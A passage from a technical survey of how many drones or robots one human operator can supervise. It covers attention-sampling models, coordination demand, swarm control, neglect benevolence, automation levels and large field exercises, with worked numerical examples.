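Senders could not test this idea because his equipment did not record the pointers and the eye movements together. Eisma and colleagues tested it with 86 university students, who watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. The overall pattern was very similar to Senders's six-dial results, but students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast pointers, even those moving away from the limit.

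The students responded to only about half of the crossings within half a second, so a model can describe how people divide their attention without showing that they divide it well enough for the job.

### Adding the cost of not looking

An instrument's bandwidth does not measure its importance. A fuel gauge changes slowly, but a pilot who fails to notice an unexpected drop may crash. In 1966 Jaime Carbonell proposed a model in which instruments queue for the pilot's attention and the pilot looks first at the one with the highest risk. The risk is the harm that would result from an instrument passing its limit, multiplied by the probability that it has done so since the pilot last looked.

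Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the fuel gauge has passed its limit, with a penalty of 500 points, and a 10 percent chance that the altimeter has, with a penalty of 40. The risks, chance times penalty, are 5 and 4, so the pilot checks the fuel gauge first. If the gauge is normal, its risk falls to almost nothing and the pilot checks the altimeter next. The fuel gauge's risk then starts to grow again.

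Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, tested the model on three pilots in a flight simulator, using electrodes to record their eye movements. They compared each instrument's predicted and actual share of looks over seven stretches of flight. The average error ranged from about 1 to 3.5 percentage points, and the model accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance overall.

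The bandwidth model did less well, and for one pilot on the final approach its predictions were negatively correlated with where he looked. Senders and colleagues explain that a pilot who controls an aircraft tightly keeps the pointers almost still. The dials seem to need little attention, but they are steady only because the pilot keeps checking them and correcting the aircraft. A designer could similarly underestimate how much attention a drone needs if it stays on course only because its operator watches it closely.

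Carbonell's model had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers took its costs from questionnaires the pilots filled in, and adjusted some of its other values to suit particular pilots and parts of the flight. The close match therefore shows that the model can describe a pilot's looks, but not that it could predict those of a new pilot using a new display. The test also compared only the share of looks at each instrument, not their order.

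Sheridan asked in 1970 how often a supervisor should look for new information if each look causes some loss of its own. As a simplified example, suppose each look loses 5 points of work elsewhere, and the rate of loss from out-of-date information starts at zero after each look and grows by 0.1 points per second every second. Looking every five seconds loses 1 point per second to the looks and an average of 0.25 to out-of-date information. Looking every 20 seconds swaps these two figures. Looking every ten seconds loses 0.5 points per second to each, the lowest total. Eisma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had tested Sheridan's model with eye tracking.

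### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

Christopher Wickens and others developed the SEEV model, which predicts where people look from four factors:

- salience, or how much something stands out, such as a flashing drone icon
- effort, or how far the eyes and head have to move, for example to a second screen
- expectancy, or how often the operator expects something to change there
- value, or how important it is not to miss a change

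Salience, expectancy and value make an operator more likely to look somewhere, and effort makes it less likely. Expectancy and value are good reasons to look, and Carbonell's model already combined similar factors. Salience and effort can pull the operator's attention away from where it is most useful. For example, a bright icon for a minor fault may draw the operator's eyes from a faint warning of a serious one.

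Eisma and colleagues varied effort by rearranging the dials. When the fast dials were mostly in the middle, the number of looks per second rose by 1.00 for each additional hertz of bandwidth. When the arrangement required the longest eye movements, the increase was only 0.44, because students looked too little at fast dials in the corners and too often at slow ones in the middle. They also detected slightly fewer crossings, 48 percent compared with 53 percent.

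These results fit SEEV but do not fully test it, because all six dials were equally important. Eisma and colleagues also describe three experiments by Fleetwood, each with five people. The time people spent looking at a dial depended on how fast it changed, how many points it was worth, whether it flashed, and how long they had to wait to see it. Eisma and colleagues cite other studies that support SEEV and describe the support as widespread. To use SEEV for a new control room, however, a designer has to estimate the value of each display, which is difficult when an operator's priorities change during a mission.

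### From dials to vehicles

Drone operators have to choose between long tasks as well as between places to look, because helping a drone can take a minute or more, while a look at a dial lasts less than a second. Wickens (2015) models how overloaded people choose among more than two tasks, a case that earlier models of multitasking generally did not cover.

The rule of two looks per cycle also fails for sudden faults. An engine may stop without any earlier change on the display, so the time between looks has to depend on how quickly the operator must respond to the fault. If a drone can glide for two minutes and the operator needs 90 seconds to land it, they have to look at it at least every 30 seconds.

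These looks leave the operator less time for interactions. With a two-second look every 30 seconds, each of the example drones takes up nearly 18 percent of the operator's time, so one person can supervise at most five.

Even five may be too many, because the operator has to interrupt long interactions to look at the other drones. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, cite a study in which remote-driving interventions averaged 161 seconds. An operator who had to look at the other vehicles every 30 seconds would have to break off an intervention of that length five times and then remember what the first vehicle was doing.

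An overview map could reduce this work because the operator can see every vehicle at once. But a map that shows only positions would not reveal a failed camera or an overheating engine.

Operators can also concentrate too narrowly when they have little to do. In a drone-control experiment, Devlin and Byham used eye tracking to follow how people's attention changed with workload. People performed worse when they used focal attention, which concentrates on one area, during periods of low workload. The researchers had not expected this. Narrow attention may have caused people to miss events elsewhere, or they may have concentrated on one area because they were already having trouble there.

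### Predicting overload from eye movements

In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) at the US Naval Research Laboratory built a model that combined fan-out with eye tracking to predict when an operator was about to fail. Drones in the task took damage if they flew through hazard areas. The model tracked changes in the time available to help the drones, and used eye fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) to track how the operator divided attention among them.

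Suppose three drones are each 60 seconds from a hazard area and each needs 25 seconds of the operator's help. The operator can save only two, even if the fan-out equation gives a limit of nine drones. An operator who spends the first 20 seconds looking at something else can save only one. A model that tracks the operator's gaze could detect that delay before any drone is damaged.

The model's predictions generalized well to variations of the original task. Breslow and colleagues then used the model during the task to warn operators when it predicted they would fail to protect a drone. These warnings halved the damage rate compared with no warnings.

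The warnings changed the outcome, which is stronger evidence of practical value than a match with recorded eye movements. But the comparison does not show how much the eye tracking contributed. A simpler alarm that sounded whenever a drone came within 30 seconds of a hazard might have worked as well, though it would have interrupted operators who were about to act. Eye fixations are also an imperfect measure of attention, since people can look at a warning without taking it in.

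### Telling the operator which robot to help

Other software advises the operator on the order of requests. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe two experiments with simulated search-and-rescue robots. The operators looked for victims in the robots' camera images and helped robots that had problems, such as getting stuck in a corner.

In the first experiment, operators did better when the robots reported their own problems, but they did worse when the display showed only the oldest request than when it showed the whole queue. All the problems took the same time to fix, so handling them in order of arrival should not have slowed the operators. Perhaps those who could see the whole queue chose robots whose surroundings they already remembered, or robots in more promising places.

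The second experiment had four kinds of problem with different repair times, and some operators saw the shortest job first. Doing the shortest job first reduces the average time until a robot is working again. If three robots need 20, 40 and 90 seconds of help, this order finishes the jobs after 20, 60 and 150 seconds, an average of about 77 seconds, while doing the longest first finishes them after 90, 130 and 150 seconds, an average of about 123 seconds.

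Operators made fewer false reports of victims when they saw the shortest job first or the whole queue than when they saw the oldest request first. Both approaches also seemed to help operators mark victims faster and recover more robots, but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Operators who saw one request at a time, in either order, missed fewer victims than those who saw the whole queue. They may have spent less time choosing a robot and more time watching the camera images.

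Sycara and Lewis conclude that software can direct an operator's attention effectively. The results support this for the shortest-job rule, but also show that a poor rule can be worse than letting the operator choose. The shortest-job rule would be dangerous if the robot that needed 90 seconds were a drone 100 seconds from a threat area. The operator would spend the first 60 seconds on the two shorter jobs, and the drone would enter the threat area before the operator had finished its new route.

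### Preventing requests from coinciding

Software can also schedule the vehicles themselves so that they do not need help at the same time. Nickerson and Skiena consider automated cars that need remote control at traffic circles. If each car needs help during the second, fifth and ninth minutes of its trip, three cars can leave one minute apart without any two needing the operator at once. But two cars that leave three minutes apart will both need help when the earlier car reaches its second circle and the later car reaches its first.

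Finding the shortest schedule becomes much harder as the number of cars grows, but Nickerson and Skiena note that a computer can still check every possibility for about five cars. Traffic is a bigger problem because it can upset the schedule. In the example, if the second car loses two minutes before its first circle, it needs help at the same time as the first car. Nickerson and Skiena conclude that if traffic can change the gaps between cars, the operator should send them one at a time. If the cars can stop safely, they can instead pull over and wait for the operator.

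### When an alarm misses the problem

An alarm can increase delays if operators trust it and check the vehicles less often. Suppose 20 problems arise in an hour. An operator without an alarm who checks every vehicle every 30 seconds notices each problem after an average of 15 seconds, for a total delay of 300 seconds. An operator with an alarm notices reported problems at once but checks the vehicles only every five minutes, so each problem the alarm misses waits an average of 150 seconds. The total delay is therefore longer with the alarm if it misses more than two of the 20 problems.

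If the alarm catches 18 of the 20 problems, the other two wait a total of 300 seconds, the same total as for all 20 without an alarm. If it catches 19, the total falls to 150 seconds. If it catches only 16, the total rises to 600 seconds, and some problems may wait almost five minutes. An alarm that catches most problems can therefore be worse than no alarm if it leads the operator to look less often.

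False alarms also take up an operator's time. If there are 12 an hour and each takes 20 seconds to rule out, the operator loses four minutes that could have gone to real problems. Unreliable predictions can have the same effect, as they did with the scheduling software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

Advice on which vehicle to help next is most useful when the software can detect nearly all problems and estimate how urgent they are and how long each will take to fix. It is riskier when serious problems are hard for the software to detect, such as a gradual drift off course caused by a faulty position sensor. The software may show the drone on its planned route and direct the operator elsewhere. The operator needs time to compare the camera image with the map to catch such faults, so the software should not fill every free moment with another request.

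## Vehicles that must cooperate

The fan-out equation assumes that an operator can deal with one vehicle without changing what the others need. This assumption fails, for example, when two robots push a box along a corridor. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, and the operator has to use the other robot to straighten it. That push turns the box again, so the first robot soon needs attention.

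A neglect time measured on one robot does not reliably predict how the pair will behave. Each robot might run unattended for 240 seconds when driving alone, like the example drone, but need a correction after only 20 seconds of pushing the box. With an interaction time of 30 seconds, NT/IT + 1 falls from 9 to 1.7, so the operator cannot quite keep both robots going.

In other jobs, the robots depend on each other less, but the operator still has to do coordination work that tests of a single robot would not measure. Robots searching a building can work separately most of the time, but the operator has to keep them from searching the same rooms. In the second escape-room simulation by Perkins and colleagues, robots sometimes block the only path, and the player has to cancel their tasks and clear the jam.

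### Measuring coordination demand

Coordination demand (CD) is the extra operator effort needed because vehicles depend on one another. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh measured it by dividing a robot's neglect time into two parts. Occupied time (OT) is the time the operator spends controlling other robots to synchronize them with this one, and free time (FT) is the rest. Then

CD = OT/NT = 1 − FT/NT.

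The result ranges from 0, when the robots need no coordination, to 1, when coordination takes up all of the neglect time. A related measure, team attention demand (TAD), is the share of the operator's whole time that the joint task takes up:

TAD = (IT + OT)/(IT + NT).

Suppose two of the example drones carry a load together. In every 270 seconds, the first drone needs 30 seconds of attention, and the second needs two corrections of 30 seconds each to stay in step. The second drone's corrections take up 60 of the first drone's 240 seconds of neglect time, so the first drone's CD is 60/240 = 0.25. The first drone takes up 30 of the second's 210 seconds of neglect time, so the second drone's CD is 30/210 = 0.14. TAD is 90/270 = 0.33 for either drone. One operator can therefore run three pairs, or six drones, compared with nine independent ones.

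For a team with several robots of each type, the researchers calculate an average CD for each type. The occupied time for one type is

OT = total interaction time with all other types / number of interactions with this type.

Neglect time is harder to measure because an operator may use one robot constantly and forget another of the same type. The researchers therefore calculate a weight that shows how evenly the operator used the robots:

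weight = interactions with this type / (number of robots × interactions with the most-used robot).

If three camera robots receive 10, 8 and 0 interactions, the weight is 18/30 = 0.6, and the three count as 1.8 evenly used robots. In a 900-second session, the operator interacts with one of them every 50 seconds on average. An evenly used robot would get attention every 1.8 × 50 = 90 seconds. Subtracting the average interaction time gives its neglect time.

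This version counts all the time spent on other types of robot as coordination, even if the operator was using them for something unrelated. It also leaves out coordination between robots of the same type. In a mixed team, CD therefore partly measures how the operator divides time between types.

### Pushing boxes and searching buildings

In the Pittsburgh researchers' first experiment, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box in three eight-minute sessions. In one session, they steered two identical robots by hand. In the other two, they could also set waypoints, once with the same pair and once with one robot replaced by a less capable one. A matching task on the same screen measured their free time.

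Nobody managed any of the matching task while steering by hand, so CD and TAD were both 1. Waypoints gave people some free time because both robots could move at once. With waypoints, TAD was significantly higher for the mixed pair than for the identical pair.

To the researchers' surprise, the two robots in the mixed pair did not differ significantly in CD. Some people dealt with the mismatch by redirecting both robots every time the box turned, while others gave the faster robot shorter paths. A third group gave both robots paths of the same length and then spent more time on the slower one.

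The second experiment involved weaker dependence. In 15-minute sessions, 19 people searched simulated damaged buildings for ten victims, using three explorers and three inspectors. The explorers could map a building with lasers but had no cameras. The inspectors had cameras, but an operator could mark a victim only in an area that an explorer had mapped. Each person worked with three versions of the team:

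- explorers with a laser range of 20 metres
- explorers with a range of 5 metres
- explorers with a range of 5 metres, each of which automatically followed an inspector

People found significantly more victims with the 20-metre range than with the 5-metre range, but the explorers' CD was also higher. The researchers had predicted this increase, even though a longer range lets the robots work farther apart, because an explorer that maps a larger area gives the inspectors more to search. For each interaction with an explorer, people had 2.3 interactions with inspectors at the longer range and 1.9 at the shorter. The higher CD may therefore reflect more searching rather than harder coordination.

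Automatic following greatly reduced the inspectors' CD and the total time people spent on control. People also found slightly more victims than with the 5-metre range alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

CD did not predict how many victims people found. A low value can mean that the robots need little coordination or that the operator has forgotten some of them. The researchers used unusual values to find sessions in which a robot got stuck or the operator ignored two robots. CD seems more useful for finding such problems than for rating a team.

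Wang, Lewis and Scerri, in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, tested automatic cooperation without measuring CD. Fourteen people each searched for victims with three robots for 20 minutes in automatic mode and 20 minutes in manual mode. In automatic mode, the robots shared their plans to avoid exploring the same places. People found significantly more victims, explored more of the building and switched between robots more often in automatic mode than in manual mode. But the robots could also plan their own routes in automatic mode, whereas in manual mode they stopped after each command. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from cooperation.

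The same uncertainty affects an experiment that Wang, Lewis and Chien describe in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, in which 30 pairs of people worked with 24 robots per pair. Pairs found 15.9 victims on average when the robots planned their own paths and shared them with nearby robots, and 12.3 when people set the waypoints. Under manual control, about four of each pair's robots never received a waypoint. The self-planning robots covered more ground, but their operators more often failed to mark a victim before it left a camera's view.

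### How effort grows with the team

Michael Lewis and his colleagues divide control tasks into three classes according to how the operator's effort grows with the number of vehicles, n. Sycara and Lewis borrow the notation from computer science:

- O(1): effort stays constant because one command serves every vehicle, for example when the operator draws a search area on a map
- O(n): effort rises in proportion to the number of vehicles because the operator serves them one by one, for example by setting waypoints for each
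- O(>n): effort rises faster than the number of vehicles because the operator coordinates them by hand, for example by timing their routes for a simultaneous attack

Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams*, associate fan-out with the O(n) class.

Suppose each command takes 30 seconds. For coordination by hand, suppose the operator also has to spend ten seconds synchronizing every pair of drones. Four drones make six pairs, eight make 28, and 16 make 120, so the total effort is:

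| Drones | One command for all | Served one by one | Coordinated by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30 seconds | 120 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 8 | 30 seconds | 240 seconds | 520 seconds |
| 16 | 30 seconds | 480 seconds | 1,680 seconds |

If all this work recurs every 270 seconds, as it would with the example drones, an operator can serve nine drones one by one but coordinate only five by hand. Controlling all the drones with a single command does not limit their number.

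Effort can stay proportional to the number of drones even when they depend on one another. If the 16 drones fly in a ring and each has to match only its two neighbours, there are 16 pairs to synchronize instead of 120, and the total effort is 640 seconds.

Adding operators also helps less when vehicles depend on one another. With independent vehicles, two operators can each take half the work. Suppose two operators share the 16 drones that all depend on one another. Commanding eight drones and synchronizing the 28 pairs among them takes each operator 520 seconds. Another 64 pairs include one drone from each operator. If both operators must take part in synchronizing these, each spends 1,160 seconds in all, only 31 percent less than one operator working alone.

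Sycara and Lewis expect O(>n) control to be extremely difficult even for small teams, and focus their research on the other two classes. A team can move between classes during a mission. One command may send 16 drones to search an area, but if the operator has to approve each target they find, the approvals are still O(n).

### One command for a group

When an operator commands a group, the interaction time is spread over its members, so groups of four raised the fan-out of the example drones from nine to 36. In the swarm system described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the operator chooses a tactic, and software breaks it into simpler actions for individual robots.

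Group commands save the most time when all the members need new instructions at the same time. The figure of 36 drones holds only if the drones in each group never need help separately. Suppose instead that each drone runs into trouble at random, every 240 seconds on average, and that its whole group stops until the operator gives a new command. The first problem in a group of four then comes after 60 seconds on average, and the fan-out equation gives 60/30 + 1 = 3 groups, or 12 drones.

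The operator also knows less about each drone and has less control over it. With nine single drones, each gets 30 seconds of the operator's attention per round, but with nine groups of four, each drone gets a quarter of that. If one drone's camera shows a car worth a second look, sending the whole group back interrupts the search. Sending back only that drone requires a separate command and leaves three to cover the area.

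Perkins studied this trade-off when he extended his fan-out model to group commands. Older models cannot represent such commands because they assume that the operator deals with one robot at a time. He found that group commands were necessary to perform well with large teams, but made it harder for the operator to see what each robot was doing (observability) and to change it (directability). The extended model accurately captured performance with both individual and group commands, and measured how much observability and directability the operator gave up for a larger team. That loss may matter little when drones are mapping a field, but much more when one of them might be about to attack the wrong vehicle.

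Sycara and Lewis point out that group commands are also limited because, apart from simple orders such as moving the whole group to a new place, designers have to decide in advance what a group can do. If the robots coordinate by exchanging messages, communication slows them down as the team grows. A swarm avoids this delay because each robot follows simple rules about its neighbours, and the group's behaviour emerges from those rules, but a swarm is hard to redirect once it is running.

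Directing part of a swarm is most valuable in places that do not suit the swarm's programmed behaviour. Sycara and Lewis describe an experiment in which 32 people guided a simulated swarm to collect information that appeared at random places. The participants either selected some of the robots and changed their behaviour, or placed beacons that influenced any robots nearby. An algorithm written for the task did better than people using either method in open spaces, but people who selected robots did better than the algorithm when there were obstacles or walls.

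An operator can also steer a group through a single robot that the others follow. In simulations by Goodrich and colleagues, a leader that attracted the other robots gave the operator more influence than a "predator" that drove them away. When robots switched to a different behaviour near a leader, the operator could influence them effectively, but the group's structure changed. When they did not switch, the group kept its structure, but the operator needed more than one leader and risked splitting the group.

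### Leaving a swarm to settle

Neglect tolerance assumes that performance declines while the operator is away, so returning early may waste the operator's time but should not harm the vehicle. With a swarm, however, leaving it alone to stabilize before giving the next command may in some cases improve the mission's result. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) calls this neglect benevolence.

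In a test of this, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots in search of 40 targets. When the operator gave the swarm a heading, each robot misread it by a different amount. Every two seconds, each robot changed its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours', so the swarm gradually converged on one direction.

Suppose three robots in a line read a command as 60, 0 and 30 degrees, and each can sense only its immediate neighbors. After one round of averaging, their headings are 30, 30 and 15 degrees. After two, they are 30, 25 and 22.5, and after three they are within four degrees of one another. A new command after the first round would introduce new errors before the robots had corrected the old ones.

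Each person searched once with no communication delay and once with a delay of ten seconds in each direction. With the delay, people gave an average of 18 commands instead of 28, and the swarm stayed better connected, but people found 16.7 targets instead of 19.9. In a third search with the same delay, a display predicted where the robots would be. People still gave 19 commands, but found 18.9 targets.

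Walker and colleagues treat the better connection as evidence of neglect benevolence, but this evidence is limited because the delay also made the swarm harder to steer, and no group found more targets by waiting longer. The search with the predictive display is more encouraging, since people gave about a third fewer commands than without a delay and found nearly as many targets.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally, proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and developed an algorithm to calculate the best time to give a command. A simple linear example shows how waiting can help. Suppose a swarm is 100 metres from a marker and moves towards it at a tenth of the remaining distance per second. The operator now wants the swarm to stop halfway. If the operator commands this at once, the swarm slows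 as it approaches the halfway point and takes 39 seconds to get within a metre of it. If the operator waits seven seconds, the swarm reaches that point on its way to the marker, and the operator can tell it to stay there.

It is hard to judge by eye when to command a swarm to change shape. In the experiments in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), people learned to approximate the best timing, and displays that made it easier to see how much the robots agreed could improve their performance. Even so, people almost always gave the command too early.

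An operator can also harm a swarm by having too much influence over it. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated robots that choose the best site in an area much as honeybees choose a nest. An operator could use beacons to attract robots to a place. Weaker beacons affected only robots that were already exploring nearby, while stronger ones also sent robots out from the hub. When the simulated operator tried to attract robots to a site without knowing that traps surrounded it, the swarm lost at most 21 percent of its robots with the weaker beacons and at least 80 percent with the stronger ones. This test does not show that weaker influence is better when the operator knows about the traps.

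Whetten and colleagues suggested that operators use spare time to return to robots early and keep their performance high, but because of neglect benevolence, doing this with a swarm could make its performance worse. If a swarm needs 60 seconds to settle and can then run well until 240 seconds have passed, an operator with only one swarm must wait a minute before correcting it. An operator who rotates among nine such swarms, spending 30 seconds on each, returns to each one after 240 seconds, so they all have time to settle.

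## How greater vehicle autonomy changes the number

More autonomous vehicles should run for longer without help and need fewer and shorter interactions, so one operator should be able to supervise more of them. The fan-out equation supports this argument if both premises hold. If better software doubles the example drone's neglect time from 240 to 480 seconds, fan-out nearly doubles from nine to 17, but only if each interaction still takes 30 seconds:

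| Interaction time | Fan-out with a neglect time of 480 seconds |
| --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 25 |
| 30 seconds | 17 |
| 45 seconds | 11 |
| 60 seconds | 9 |
| 90 seconds | 6 |

If interaction time more than doubles, fan-out falls below nine despite the longer neglect time.

### Harder requests

Interaction time may rise because software tends to take over the easiest requests first. Suppose six of every seven requests from the example drone are routine and take 20 seconds each, while the seventh takes 90. The average is 30 seconds. If new software handles all the routine ones, the drone runs for 1,680 seconds (28 minutes) between hard requests. Its neglect time is seven times as long, but fan-out rises only from nine to 19 because every interaction now takes 90 seconds. A designer who still assumed 30 seconds would predict a fan-out of 57.

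If the operator also needs 60 seconds to reorient after 28 minutes away, each interaction takes 150 seconds and fan-out is 12. Fan-out would fall below the original nine only if reorienting took more than two minutes, so in this example harder requests reduce the benefit of autonomy without cancelling it. They also mean that when two drones need help at once, the second waits 90 seconds, where before it would usually have waited 20.

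### Too little trust and too much

A longer neglect time does not help if operators don't rely on it, as in the model by Perkins and colleagues. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues, describes experiments by Ruff and others (2002, 2004) in which people controlled up to four simulated drones. When the automation was less reliable, people trusted it less as the number of drones rose, which was part of the reason their performance fell. They trusted it more when they took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions, and higher levels of automation made their performance worse.

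Improving reliability may remove operators' distrust of automation, but if the automation is very reliable, they may become complacent and stop checking for failures, which makes them more likely to miss one. If the drone's neglect time doubles to 480 seconds but its operator takes 30 seconds longer to notice each problem, the revised fan-out equation gives 480/(30 + 30) + 1 = 9, the same as before.

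Dixon, Wickens and others found in 2004 and 2005 that reliable automation reduced workload and could let one person control several drones. But performance still fell as workload increased, even when the automation was perfectly reliable.

### From one air vehicle to twelve

Cummings and colleagues compared the largest number of vehicles operators controlled effectively in each of several studies. They also rated how much each system automated navigation and mission decisions. In the table, "none" means the operator decided without help and "full" means the software acted alone. Software kept the aircraft in stable flight in every case.

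| System | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small drones, no aids | None | None | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Consent | None | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | None | Consent | 2 |
| Drones in Ruff's experiments | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones that proposed plans | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options or consent | 5 |
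| Search munitions | Full | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Full | Consent | 12 |

The number of vehicles one operator can supervise generally rises with automation. The first three rows come from Dixon's work on small drones, where the operator managed both the route and the camera. Sound alerts improved only the tasks they were for, whereas automating one task also improved others, presumably because it freed the operator's attention. Operators could control about four or five drones with management by consent for both navigation and mission decisions. The numbers reached eight and 12 only when software did all the navigation.

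The evidence for automating mission decisions is weaker. The Tomahawk operators supervised the most vehicles even though their system needed their consent to act. Ruff and others also found that performance was better under management by consent than under management by exception, in which the system acts unless the operator objects. Automating navigation therefore seems to have mattered more than removing the need for approvals.

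But the missions differed as well as the automation. Tomahawks and search munitions fly one way at high speed, which leaves little time to intervene, so their operators may have managed more vehicles because each needed few decisions. Ruff's participants controlled no more than four drones, so four may not have been their limit. The figure of eight search munitions comes from a demonstration that assumed the vehicles could find targets and choose which of them would attack, which no operational system could do at the time. The other figures come from experiments with human operators in simulators. Cummings and colleagues assigned the automation levels afterwards and describe them as approximate.

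The number also depends on what counts as good performance. For the drones attacking air defences, Cummings and colleagues report a model that added up the costs of fuel, missed targets and delays. Performance became significantly worse beyond about five drones, but the best number was between two and four.

Simulated ground robots gave similar numbers in this period, from about one of Olsen and Wood's simple robots to nine of their planning robots.

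### Fifteen drones in a headset

The drones in the 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues were more autonomous. They selected which building surfaces to inspect, planned their own paths and flew home when their batteries ran low. The pilot saw a miniature three-dimensional model of the site in a mixed-reality headset and could zoom in on any drone that needed help.

Xu and colleagues predicted a fan-out of 10.6, then had six experienced pilots each supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes at a time. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as which buildings had drones working on them and why any drones had stopped. An awareness score of 1 means every answer was right.

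| Drones | Waypoints covered per drone | Total waypoints | Awareness of mission progress | Awareness of drone status | Workload rating (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 6.3 |

The amount of work done fits the prediction fairly well, since each drone covered almost as many waypoints in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of five, but fewer in a fleet of 15. However, the site had only 532 waypoints, and 15 drones covered about 90 percent of them, so the drop may be partly due to a lack of remaining waypoints rather than the operator's limited attention.

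Pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell by about a quarter when the fleet grew from five drones to ten, which was still below the predicted limit of 10.6. The fan-out equation estimated how many drones a pilot could keep working, without accounting for whether the pilot could keep track of them. With 15 drones, pilots mostly just responded to alerts. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and would supervise 15 only in a simulator. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and five to ten as the practical range. Even that range is uncertain, because the study had only six pilots and their scores varied widely.

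### One commander and a hundred robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which held six field exercises at army training sites built to resemble towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's robots at the final exercise in November 2021. They concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

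Small drones and wheeled robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and a high-value target, and had to secure the target once they found it. Simulated enemies could disable a robot, which then drove to a "medic" or flew back to the launch area.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. To search a building, the commander chose the building and a tactic, and software could pick suitable robots nearby. The robots planned their own paths. The team had planned much of the mission in advance, and the commander started the plan in stages.

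The robots' busiest launch was on November 16, when DARPA had invited visitors. The opening plan used eight tactics to send out 91 real robots, an average of about 11 per tactic. In the first 35 minutes, 74 different robots went out, but simulated enemies soon disabled many of them. The team later added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though they were not all real and did not all work at the same time. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at once, but all of them were simulated.

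Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts and in 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1 percent), or about half an hour in total. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the estimates.

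Overload depended on more than the number of robots. The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. The communication network kept failing, and the commander was trying to get tactics to work. On the visitors' day, 16 percent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range, compared with 5 percent afterwards. The commander reported high stress during those 35 minutes, and Adams and colleagues think stress raised the estimates of physical workload.

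One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the drones. It assigned both real and simulated ones, and launching a real drone could have endangered the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. This work grew with the number of drones, as it does whenever an operator handles vehicles one by one.

The overload figure is only a rough estimate. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job, but an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so they took the value for visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and they filled the gaps with randomly drawn values.

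The commander also had help. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and revived disabled drones, and a team member told the commander which plans and tactics to use. The exercise shows that one trained person can issue the commands for a swarm of this size, but not that one person can do all the work or make all the decisions.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* reports that the other OFFSET team demonstrated one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This figure does not measure the user's workload.

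### When the swarm changes size

The number of working robots in OFFSET changed constantly as batteries ran out and enemies disabled robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines how such changes affect the person watching. In two online experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and they reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

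After the number of drones fell by two or four, people tended to rate their workload the same as or higher than when the number had not changed. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. These differences disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Larger increases made people less accurate, and larger decreases made them more accurate.

If the same happens in real operations, taking two drones away from an overloaded operator may not relieve the operator immediately. Hunt and colleagues think some of the earlier workload lingers, but participants may also have stayed close to the rating they had just given, which would produce the same pattern. The participants did not control any drones, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most monitoring of this kind.

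Hunt and colleagues explain the larger changes by saying that a big jump resets the viewer's workload. This explanation needs another test because their preprint had a different hypothesis, that larger jumps would move workload further from its normal level. The results contradict the preprint's hypothesis and fit only the published one.

### One sentence for five drones

Language models can further reduce the effort of giving commands. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026), the operator writes one sentence, such as a request to check whether any houses are on fire. A language model writes code to run the mission, and an image model marks places to inspect on an aerial map. Other software divides these places among the drones, and a smaller model on each drone checks the drone's camera images. In 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, the system found the incident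 244 times.

Writing the sentence takes no longer for five drones than for one, but the operator still has to check the results. The drones reported a median of 37 images per mission. Depending on the kind of incident, typically 57 to 95 percent of the reported images showed it. If each image took ten seconds to check, 37 would take just over six minutes, about as long as five drones spent flying the mission. The operator would then spend the interaction time checking reports instead of giving commands.

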